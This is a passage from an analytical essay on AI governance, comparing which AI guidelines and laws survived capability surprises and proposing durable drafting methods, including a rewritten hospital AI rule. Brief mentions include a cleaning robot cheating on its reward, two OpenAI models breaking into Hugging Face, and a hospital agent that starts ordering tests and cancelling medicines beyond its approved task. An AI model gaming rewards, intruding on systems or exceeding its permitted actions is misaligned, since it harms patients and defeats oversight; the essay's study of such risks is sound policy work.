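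The European Commission's bans, Germany's Rule 9 for driverless cars and ordinary discrimination law all concern what someone does to other people, and none of them needed rewriting for language models. Compute thresholds and Parliament's definition of a smart robot concern kinds of machine, and both left out systems that their drafters would have wanted to cover.

To last, a rule must address the right subject and also tie its duties to a harm or a decision. New York's law is about hiring, but its duties begin only when software issues "simplified output". The duties the European Commission proposed in 2021 depended on a provider's stated purpose, and the diplomats' draft on autonomous weapons covers only attacks without human intervention.

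With that change, the explanation fits most of the cases in the table, though partly because the change came from those cases. It doesn't fit the two OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face. Nobody had used them to make decisions about people, and a rule that applied only after harm occurred would have come too late. For dangers of that size, somebody has to examine the model beforehand, so the law needs some way to identify which models to examine.

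### Authors close to the research

People with technical expertise worked on both the analyses that lasted and the ones that failed. Most of Weidinger's team worked at DeepMind, and machine-learning researchers wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety," the 2016 paper that described a cleaning robot cheating on its reward. Both papers have held up well. But Frey and Osborne also had machine-learning researchers help them label jobs, Bender and Gebru underestimated language models despite knowing them well, and OpenAI's release plan for GPT-2 did not fit its next model, GPT-3.

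*The Ethics of AI Ethics* (Hagendorff, 2019), which compared 21 prominent guidelines, suggests why closeness to the technology helps less than one might expect. None of the guidelines discussed the danger of a malevolent general AI, and hardly any dealt with automated propaganda or deepfakes. Hagendorff thought they might have omitted general AI because their authors mostly had backgrounds in computer science, and added that "real" experts generally regarded the idea of strong AI as "rather absurd".

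People close to the research know what already exists, and that knowledge would have helped the Commission and WHO in 2021. But they also tend to share their colleagues' expectations about what will come next, which were often too low in this period. The bans in the AI Act have lasted, although the officials and politicians who wrote them had no research background.

### Trends and lists of products

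Kokotajlo reasoned from a trend in language models, and Webb used patents, which show what companies are working on as well as what they already sell. Both forecasts aged better than WHO's and the Commission's descriptions of the products of the time.

But a compute threshold also relies on a trend, as did Frey and Osborne's belief in 2023 that a shortage of new text would hold models back. Both trends were real, but the models' abilities also depended on other things. Discrimination law, one of the most durable items in the comparison, involves no forecast. Following a trend seems to help in predicting technology but to matter much less in writing duties.

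### Provision for revision

WHO said in 2021 that it might update its guidance, and it did. The European Commission also proposed updating powers that year, but they did not cover models without a stated use. New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection could not change the wording of the city council's law. A power to revise helps only if it covers the part that fails, and drafters have to guess in advance which part that will be.

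Medicine has a longer record of revision, and doctors have kept a specific code of ethics in force for well over a century by rewriting it. *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019) cites the American Medical Association's highly detailed code, whose first version dates from 1847. That version dealt only with professional conduct and stressed a paternalistic duty to benefit patients. The profession later gave more weight to patients' autonomy, and grave abuses often prompted such changes in medical ethics.

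Revision therefore helps explain how long a fault lasts, but less so why some analyses had few faults to begin with. Weidinger and colleagues also expected to update their list, though most of it would have held up without an update.

### Principles too broad to fail

One possible objection to this comparison is that it rewards vagueness, since a statement that commits nobody to anything can't fail. Surveys of guidelines give this objection considerable support. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) examined 84 documents containing principles or guidelines, 88% of them released after 2016. Transparency appeared in 73 and justice or fairness in 68, but no principle appeared in all 84.

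The guidelines used the same words but disagreed in substance. On transparency, some recommended that developers disclose source code, and others that they disclose a system's limitations. Several called for more public trust in AI, while one warned against trusting it too much. Calls for larger and more diverse data sets to reduce bias conflicted with calls to give people more control over their data. The collection included both Parliament's report on robots and the German report on driverless cars, so people writing about different kinds of machines could endorse the same principles.

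Mittelstadt argues that words such as "fairness" and "dignity" have conflicting meanings, and that guidelines leave developers to choose among them. Hagendorff describes an experiment in which 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers judged ethical dilemmas from their field. Those who had seen a professional code of ethics did not answer significantly differently from those who had not.

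UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) is a harder test for the sceptic, because many of its 141 paragraphs are specific. The member states of UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, adopted the text in November 2021, a year before ChatGPT. They declined to give a single definition of AI because it "would need to change over time", and instead described AI systems loosely as technologies leading to "outcomes such as prediction and decision-making". The OECD later felt it had to add "content" to its own list of outputs, but UNESCO's wording already allowed for it with "such as".

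Several of the specific clauses have lasted:

- Governments should ensure that people can easily tell whether they are dealing with a living being or an AI system, and can refuse and ask for a human.
- They should assess how AI affects the owners of works used to train it. Anthropic's settlement with authors came four years later.
- They should study harms to mental health, including depression, social isolation and addiction. Weidinger and colleagues, writing at about the same time, underestimated these harms.

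A government can write the clause on disclosure into law, an inspector can check compliance, and the clause applies to any chatbot, however capable. The clauses on training and mental health are a weaker answer to the sceptic, because they are exact about the subject but call only for research and assessment.

Other specific clauses fit the present badly. UNESCO wanted humans always to take the final decision on diagnosis and treatment. The later stages of Utah's pilots depart from this, since the AI issues a prescription before a physician reviews it. When someone at home follows a chatbot's advice, the clause is satisfied but useless, because the human who decides is the patient. UNESCO also placed chatbots in a paragraph on human-robot interaction, next to toy robots. It asked that any AI method be proportionate to "a given legitimate aim", which makes sense if an institution has chosen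 the system for a purpose, so the text still relied on the deployment assumption even though it declined to define AI.

In March 2023 UNESCO stated, according to Fox News, that the Recommendation provided all necessary safeguards. In June it added a policy paper on applying the Recommendation to foundation models (UNESCO's *Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). *Framework, Standards, Applications and Best practices of Responsible AI* (2025) reports that UNESCO also produced separate guidelines on generative AI for regulators, providers, institutions and individual users. Education is part of UNESCO's own field, and UN Geneva's *UNESCO unveils new AI roadmap for classrooms* (2023) reports that fewer than 10% of schools and universities then followed formal guidance on tools such as ChatGPT. The Recommendation had identified the right problems, but teachers needed more practical guidance, closer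 to instructions.

A text, or at least an individual clause, can therefore be both specific and lasting. The disclosure duty is both because it describes a person's situation without specifying how the machine works.

### Old principles and new cases

Some philosophers think the search for new principles was a mistake. Fossheim, in *Artificial intelligence*, argues that research ethics already had what it needed in respect for persons, good consequences, justice and integrity, though he accepts that people must think through new situations afresh. *Technology as uncharted territory* (2024) also questions treating AI as ethically new. It reports that the publication of AI principles peaked around 2018 and that many ethicists now consider them insufficient at best.

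In his best example, Fossheim argues that a researcher may not list an AI as co-author, because an author takes responsibility for a paper's contents and an AI does not. This reason applies however well the AI writes. Publishers have given a weaker reason for restricting AI. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) found policies stating that language models cannot replicate "human creative and critical thinking", and recommended basing restrictions on reliability and accountable use in particular tasks instead. A publisher that relies on a claim about ability has to defend it again with each new model, including models that settle open problems in mathematics.

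The eight cases mostly support Fossheim. New York did not need a new idea of equal treatment, and WHO kept all six of its principles. The step that usually failed was turning a principle into a duty about a machine, though that step is most of a drafter's work.

*Mapping the Ethics of Generative AI* (Hagendorff 2024) provides some evidence on the other side. It reviewed 179 publications and sorted 378 ethical issues into 19 topics. Compared with earlier surveys of guidelines, it found new topics such as jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards), hallucination and alignment, while accountability had become less important. Part of this shift may reflect who was writing, because the review covered research literature rather than guidelines. A new topic does not necessarily require a new principle. Hallucination can lead a lawyer to cite an invented case, for example, but courts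 punished lawyers for misleading them long before chatbots could invent cases. Alignment is harder to fit under older principles, because there was little reason for earlier professional codes to cover whose values a machine should learn.

### Mistakes and bad luck

An assumption was unreasonable if evidence published before the text was finished contradicted it, and the writers could have allowed for that evidence with little extra work. WHO's sentence about specific tasks was unreasonable by this test, because WHO only had to qualify it. The Commission would have had more work, but it could have asked which duties the maker of GPT-3 would have. The legislators who set fixed compute thresholds also neglected published evidence of gains in training efficiency.

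Frey and Osborne in 2013, Bostrom in 2014, and the EU's legislators on reinforcement learning were unlucky. The European Parliament in 2017 was mostly unlucky too. The New York City Council had more reason to doubt its assumption, because contrary evidence existed, though not from hiring. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) had less excuse in April 2023, when anyone could paste a CV into ChatGPT.

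The texts of 2021 come closest to a controlled comparison. Weidinger and colleagues, the Stanford researchers who wrote about foundation models, the Commission and WHO could all read much the same published results. Only the two research groups used them, which shows that this kind of foresight was possible. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since the researchers had chosen to write about language models, while WHO also had to advise hospitals on software for newborn babies.

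### What eight cases cannot show

These eight cases were chosen because they are well known and instructive, so the sample would miss a guideline that has worked since 2016 without attracting attention. Language models, or the ways developers later improved them, also broke every assumption in the table, so the cases can't show which texts would hold up after a different kind of surprise.

Eight cases are also too few to choose among four explanations. Suppose none of the four had anything to do with durability, and each matched each case by the toss of a coin. The chance that a given explanation matches at least six of the eight cases is

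$$\frac{28 + 8 + 1}{256} \approx 0.14$$

The chance that at least one of four independent explanations does so is $1 - (219/256)^4$, or about 46%. The reasons for preferring rules about harms and decisions, which readers can follow in each case, therefore support that preference more than the count does.

*Worldwide AI ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2023) offers a starting point for a better sample. The team objected to earlier surveys that had selected documents by popularity. They took documents from two public inventories, with 167 and 90 entries, removed duplicates and searched for more, ending with 200 documents from 37 countries. Team members coded these by hand, and one person then reviewed all the coding.

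The inventories hold mainly guidelines, so a study of technological assumptions would also need bills, forecasts and safety arguments. Two people should identify each text's assumptions independently, and someone else should judge whether those assumptions held. The sample should also include texts about older technologies, so that the results don't depend on language models alone. Anyone doing this work now knows about ChatGPT, which makes it hard to read a text from 2019 without looking for the assumption that failed. Researchers could avoid that problem by recording the assumptions in current laws and guidelines and checking them in five years.

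## How to write guidance that survives capability surprises

Legislators and hospital managers have to write rules now, before they can see which of today's assumptions will fail. A capability surprise, meaning an ability that appears earlier than expected or in a different order, can undo those rules within months. Drafters can reduce the damage by limiting how much of a rule depends on AI developing as they expect.

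### Collingridge's dilemma

In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained why rules for new technology so often come at the wrong time. While a technology is young, people can change it easily but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. Once the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow", as Genus and Stirling quote from his book in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*.

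Language models fit this pattern. When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in 2019, only a few companies were building such models, and governments could have imposed documentation rules with little resistance. But there was hardly any evidence of harm. By late 2026 so many people and businesses depended on such models that any major change would have met strong opposition.

Collingridge thought control was still possible. Since people will make mistakes about technology, he advised them to prefer options whose mistakes they can discover quickly and correct cheaply. Projects with long lead times, large units and specialised infrastructure, such as nuclear power, do badly by this standard. The same reasoning applies to rules. A hospital that keeps a list of approved tools can change it, but a mistake will be expensive to fix if the hospital has written its approval process into a five-year software contract.

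*Social Control of Technological Risks*, by the environmental law professor Parson, compares the dilemma with about forty years of experience and finds it less disabling than its starkest versions suggest. New technologies often do harm in ways that people already understand, as when a novel factory emits a familiar pollutant. Control is harder when a technology gives people a general ability and the harm depends on what they do with it. It is also harder when one name covers many different activities, and Parson's examples include artificial intelligence.

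Drafters can start from known harms. In 2021, every doctor knew that a tenfold overdose can kill, even though nobody could have listed everything a language model would do in a hospital. A rule about checking doses relies on that medical knowledge, which is older and more reliable than predictions about what models will do.

### Technology-neutral rules

Lawyers have long debated a similar idea, called technology neutrality. A technology-neutral law regulates an activity or its effects without naming a technique. Emissions trading is a standard example, because it puts a price on carbon dioxide and lets companies decide how to emit less. Supporters expect such laws to need fewer revisions and not to favour one company's method over another's.

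A technology-neutral law is also harder to dodge. Wang and colleagues cite European rules on genetically modified crops, which applied to plants altered by recombinant DNA technology, a way of splicing genes. Seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation, which cause random genetic changes and can produce crops with similar commercial advantages. Those crops fell outside the rules, though they may be at least as risky.

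One objection is that neutral wording becomes vague. A law that requires "appropriate safeguards" covers any future system, but a hospital buying software this year can't tell which safeguards it needs. Koops, in *Should ICT Regulation Be Technology-Neutral?*, treats this as a trade-off between legal certainty now and room for later developments. He proposes mixing abstract and concrete rules at different levels of law and evaluating them periodically.

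A law can also depend on assumptions about a technology without naming it. In *Reverse Engineering Informational Privacy Law*, Birnhack recommended reading laws to find these assumptions, and applied this method to the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive. He found it more technologically neutral than one might expect of a text from the early 1990s, but it still contained hidden assumptions, and he concluded that pure neutrality is largely a myth. The European Commission wanted the definition of AI in its 2021 proposal for the AI Act to be as neutral as possible, but the proposal still assumed that an AI system would be a product with one stated purpose.

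Abrupt technological changes cause the most trouble. Whitley, in *On technology neutral policies for e-identity*, argues from British experience that technology-neutral law fails to deal with developments such as zero-knowledge systems, which let someone prove a fact, such as being over 18, without revealing anything else. A law that favors neither passports nor identity cards can still assume that people must show who they are.

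In late 2023 France, Germany and Italy cited technology neutrality in opposing the AI Act's planned rules for general-purpose models, insisting that the Act should regulate applications and not the technology itself. *Technology neutrality as a way to future proof regulation* convincingly concludes that the chapter on these models made the Act more durable, because the law would otherwise have missed them. A drafter should care less about whether a clause names a technology than about whether it leaves out systems that can do the same harm.

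Bennett Moses, a law professor, goes further and argues that neutral drafting doesn't work when technology keeps changing. She would aim instead for a legal system that continues to treat technologies fairly as they develop. On that view, drafters also need to give someone the job of noticing when a rule stops working and the power to change it.

### Choosing what triggers a duty

Duties tied to a harm or a decision lasted best in the eight cases, and discrimination law is the clearest example. Their weakness is that they often take effect only after somebody has suffered the harm, noticed it and complained.

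For some dangers that is too late, and Wang and colleagues accept rules about the technology itself if three conditions hold: a neutral rule is impractical; the risk is severe, plausible and due to the technology; and the benefits of the technology-specific rule outweigh its costs. Controls on nuclear material meet these conditions, since no court can undo a meltdown. They also suggest that a duty to build filters into image generators might qualify, because filters could stop people from making fake sexual images of real people, which spread faster than anyone can remove them.

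Drafters who need to act before harm occurs can tie duties to what a system does in tests. If a model can help a novice with a dangerous task, the duty applies however much compute its training used, so more efficient training doesn't weaken the rule as it weakens a compute threshold. The AI Act partly works this way, because evaluations can show that a model has the "high impact capabilities" that bring the strictest duties. Utah ties supervision to results in its prescribing pilots, where the AI gains independence only after physicians have checked a set number of its decisions.

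A serious weakness of tests is that a model may do poorly because of how it was tested. If a model fails to find a security flaw, it might still find one if another tester gave it better instructions or more tools. California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed but the governor vetoed, would have required developers to assess before release whether a model could cause or materially enable critical harm. Wang and colleagues cite the bill as an example of the trouble with testing a model alone. A rule based on tests should therefore specify the model, tools and instructions that testers must use, and require a new test when any of them changes.

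### Noticing when a rule has stopped working

Drafters can list the assumptions a rule depends on and, next to each one, a signal that would show it has failed. The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, developed a planning method of this kind for the US Army. Planners using it name "signposts", events that would warn them that an assumption is failing.

New York City could have chosen a signal for reviewing its assumption that hiring software returns a score or a choice. A suitable signal would have been a yearly survey in which more than a tenth of recruiters said they used AI to summarise CVs. This would not have changed the law, but the city council would have known when to reopen it.

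Wang and colleagues describe a way to find assumptions that aren't written in the text. One first lists the practical barriers to a harmful act, then checks which existing laws depend on those barriers, and finally asks whether AI weakens any of the barriers. In their example, biological weapons, many controls rely on dangerous materials and laboratory equipment being hard to obtain. Those controls still work if AI only makes knowledge easier to get, but not if it finds a route that uses unrestricted materials.

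The method can't catch an assumption that none of the drafters notices, and people with the same background tend to overlook the same things. Each signal also needs a number, a date and a named person who has to report it, because a signal is useless if nobody looks at it.

Scenarios help drafters find what the list has missed. Drafters take a nearly finished rule and imagine that an ability arrives two years early, that abilities arrive in a different order, or that people get the technology through another channel. For each case, they write down who would have a duty, what that person would do, and whether anyone could check. Parson suggests asking, "how might people want to use this capability?" If the WHO had asked that about GPT-3 in 2021, patients typing in their symptoms would have been an obvious answer.

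Bank supervisors have tested banks against imagined recessions since the 2008 financial crisis, and their experience also shows how scenarios fail. In the US Federal Reserve's severe scenario for 2022, short-term interest rates stayed near zero. Instead, rates rose quickly, which reduced the value of the bonds that banks held, and Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023. The bank was not yet required to take the test, but that scenario would not have exposed the problem anyway. Some of the people who write the scenarios should therefore have had no part in writing the rule.

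### Making rules easier to change

In adaptive governance, which began in environmental management, officials expect to revise a rule, so they collect evidence on how it works and change it in small steps. Reuel and Undheim (2024), in *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance*, want governments to set binding minimum standards and keep improving them as knowledge grows. They propose permanent committees inside government, with outside experts, whose recommendations could become requirements through a shorter procedure than usual. They would start with a few pilot rules rather than make everything adaptive at once.

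One way to make guidance more durable is to put lasting duties in a law and technical details in a document that officials can amend quickly. The AI Act lets the Commission amend its compute threshold, so Reuel and Undheim are mistaken when they criticise the Act for having no provision for updating it. The Code of Practice for general-purpose models is even easier to revise. Drafters may still make the wrong part easy to amend, as the Commission did with the updating powers it proposed in 2021. They can reduce this risk by checking each assumption on their list and, if one seems fragile, putting the wording that depends on it where it can be easily changed.

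A law can also set a date for its own review or expiry. Under a review clause, officials must examine the law by that date, but it stays in force if they do nothing. Under a sunset clause, the law expires unless the legislature renews it. The review clauses in the AI Act as adopted in 2024 require the Commission to consider every year whether the bans and the list of high-risk uses need changing.

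There is little evidence yet on how such clauses work for AI, but other fields have used them for decades. Molloy, Mousmouti and De Vrieze (2022) examined sunset clauses for the Westminster Foundation for Democracy and found that drafters often write them ambiguously and that the clauses may not lead to a meaningful review. A sunset clause can even do harm, because legislators may examine a bill less carefully if they expect to look at it again, and the later review may then be perfunctory.

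Temporary laws end more often than people assume. In *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation*, Bar-Siman-Tov (2017) reports on Israel's parliament, where such laws grew from 3.49% of all legislation in the first parliament to 15.41% in the nineteenth. Most of the temporary laws he studied expired, but he found a wide gap between the theory that legislators use them to experiment and learn and how the parliament used them.

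A 2025 study by Jones and Quandt provides a longer comparison, covering American states from 1963 to 2022. It distinguishes between agency sunsets, rule sunsets and executive-led sunsets, according to *New Research* from the Cicero Institute, which employs Quandt. The Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* summarises the results. Agency sunsets produced the most consistent gains, though these varied a good deal between states. Rule sunsets helped only when legislators really examined the rule and it lapsed unless they acted. The study concerns government efficiency, so it doesn't show that sunsets keep rules up to date with technology, but it fits the findings of Molloy and colleagues. A review date is useful if missing it has consequences and somebody has the time and data for a proper review.

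### Rewriting a hospital rule

Suppose a hospital has this rule: "Staff may use only AI tools that the hospital has approved for a named purpose." The rule is short enough for everyone to remember, and it works well for a program that looks for broken bones in X-rays, because a committee can test the program on old X-rays before approving it. Anyone who rewrites the rule should try to keep both advantages.

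The rule depends on at least three assumptions, and the hospital could watch for the failure of each.

| Assumption | Signal that it has failed |
|---|---|
| AI reaches staff through the hospital | In an anonymous survey, more than 5% of staff have used another AI tool for work in the past month |
| A tool does only what the committee approved it for | An update adds a function, or the tool produces a kind of output that nobody at the hospital has tested |
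| Software waits for a person to act on its output | A tool gets an account that can change records or place orders |

A new version could read as follows:

1. Whoever makes a decision about a patient's care is responsible for it. Before acting on anything an AI system has produced, that person checks it against the patient's record or the hospital's own reference works. This applies on any device.
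2. Staff enter details that could identify a patient only into systems covered by a data agreement with the hospital.
3. The hospital tests each kind of output on its own past cases before staff rely on it. If a tool produces an untested kind of output, staff pass it to a specialist, who examines the case independently.
4. Software may draft orders for tests and medicines. It may place, change or cancel them only if the AI committee has permitted that type of order, within limits that the ordering system enforces.
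5. A separate schedule lists the tested outputs and permitted orders. The committee can amend it within a week.
6. Each entry in the schedule lapses after a year unless the committee renews it on the basis of results. A named member reports on the three signals every quarter.

This is much longer than one sentence, but most staff need to remember only the first two points. The others mainly concern the committee and the people who run the hospital's computers.

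### Three surprises at the hospital

A junior doctor needs an antibiotic dose at three in the morning for a child with poor kidney function, and she asks a free chatbot on her own phone. The old rule forbids this because nobody approved the chatbot. But the hospital can't see her phone, so she mostly learns to keep quiet about it, and she has no guidance on what to do with the answer.

Under the new rule she may ask a chatbot if she leaves out identifying details, but she must look up the dose in the hospital's prescribing guide before she prescribes. The hospital still can't see her phone, but it can have a pharmacist check the prescription, which may catch a wrong dose whether it came from a chatbot, a textbook or a tired doctor. Privacy remains a weak point, since a rare disease and an age may identify a child even without a name.

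Next, the supplier updates the program that finds broken bones, and it begins to mark possible lung tumours on chest X-rays, though nobody requested this. The old rule prohibits staff from using the program for a purpose the committee hasn't approved, but a radiologist who has seen the mark can't forget it. If the patient has cancer and she ignores the mark, as the rule requires, she fails the patient.

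Under the new rule, she examines the X-ray herself, and the committee tests the new function before anyone relies on it, because a tool that works well elsewhere may not work well here. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) mentions a model that detected brain tumours well in scans from one medical centre but much less well in similar scans from another.

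Suppose the hospital takes 10,000 chest X-rays a year and 100 of them show a tumour. If the program finds 90 of those and wrongly marks 5% of the other 9,900, it produces 90 correct marks and 495 false ones. The share of marks that are correct is

$$\frac{90}{90 + 495} \approx 15\%$$

The committee then has to decide whether finding some tumours earlier is worth 495 false alarms, and whether the radiologists have time for 585 extra examinations. The new rule leaves both decisions to the committee, but makes sure that it considers them and has the figures.

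The last surprise is an assistant that becomes an agent. The hospital approved it for "help with discharging patients", which so far has meant writing letters. After an update, it also orders blood tests and cancels medicines it classifies as unnecessary. All of this is arguably help with discharging patients, so the old rule allows it.

Under the new rule the assistant can only draft these orders, and the ordering system rejects anything more. The committee might later permit it to order routine blood tests, up to one a day for each patient, while still requiring a doctor's signature to cancel a medicine. However, a doctor with 80 drafts to sign may approve them all without reading them. The limits also fail if the assistant can use a doctor's login, so the hospital should add secure logins to its list of assumptions and treat any order without a matching permission as a sign that this assumption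 has failed.

The new rule does better in all three cases, but this is an easy test because its author knew about the surprises in advance. The rule also makes a fragile assumption, that a clinician's check improves the result. If a model becomes better than the radiologists at reading a certain kind of scan, they may overrule it mostly when it is right. The hospital could look for this by comparing a sample of overruled readings with what later happened to the patients. If the overruling did more harm than good, the committee would have to rewrite the first point, which is supposed to be the stable part.

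### Legal certainty, capture and cost

Rules that keep changing make it hard for companies and staff to know what they must do. Reuel and Undheim suggest publishing a timetable for revisions, explaining each change, and allowing a period in which people may follow either the old version or the new one. That works for most changes, but waiting would be dangerous if a tool had begun to recommend wrong doses, so the committee also needs the power to suspend an entry in the schedule immediately. A nurse at the hospital who followed the schedule in force on the day should not face discipline because the committee changed it a week later.

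A greater danger is capture, in which an industry comes to dominate the decisions of the body that regulates it. Most people who understand the newest models work for the companies that make them, and frequent revisions give those companies more chances to lobby. Even without lobbying, a few experts can dominate a field. Genus and Stirling give the example of Kehoe, the leading authority on lead in the 1930s, whose findings determined a mistaken limit for safe exposure.

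Parson would still delegate more decisions to technically competent bodies, and he acknowledges that this takes some authority away from elected ones. The legal scholar Paul Ohm has argued the opposite, that legislators should write technology-specific laws, partly because such laws go out of date and have to return to parliament for debate. Ohm's approach suits questions of values, such as whether the police may use face recognition, but it is too slow for deciding how to test a model that changes every few months. Elected bodies could reasonably decide which harms matter and who is responsible, and leave tests and limits to the expert body.

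The expert body then needs critics with real power. Collingridge wanted the groups affected by a technology to share power, each with a veto, and expected experts to disagree in public. Genus and Stirling point out that he never explained how to choose those groups or ensure they had influence. The hospital could give a patients' representative and a clinician from outside the committee the right to demand a new test of any tool. It could also bar whoever negotiated a tool's purchase from voting on its renewal.

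Revision also takes time that people could spend on other work. If the hospital's schedule has 60 entries and each yearly review takes ten hours, the committee needs 600 hours a year. Reviews on that scale would probably become as perfunctory as the ones Molloy and colleagues describe. If the committee reviews the ten riskiest entries every year and the other 50 every three years, the total falls to

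$$10 \times 10 + \frac{50 \times 10}{3} \approx 267 \text{ hours}$$

An entry that lapses because the committee is busy can also harm patients, for example if a program that warns of dangerous drug combinations stops working over a holiday. The hospital should give such tools a review date without automatic expiry. Expiry suits permissions better, such as an agent's authority to place orders, because when that authority lapses, the agent goes back to drafting orders for a doctor to sign.
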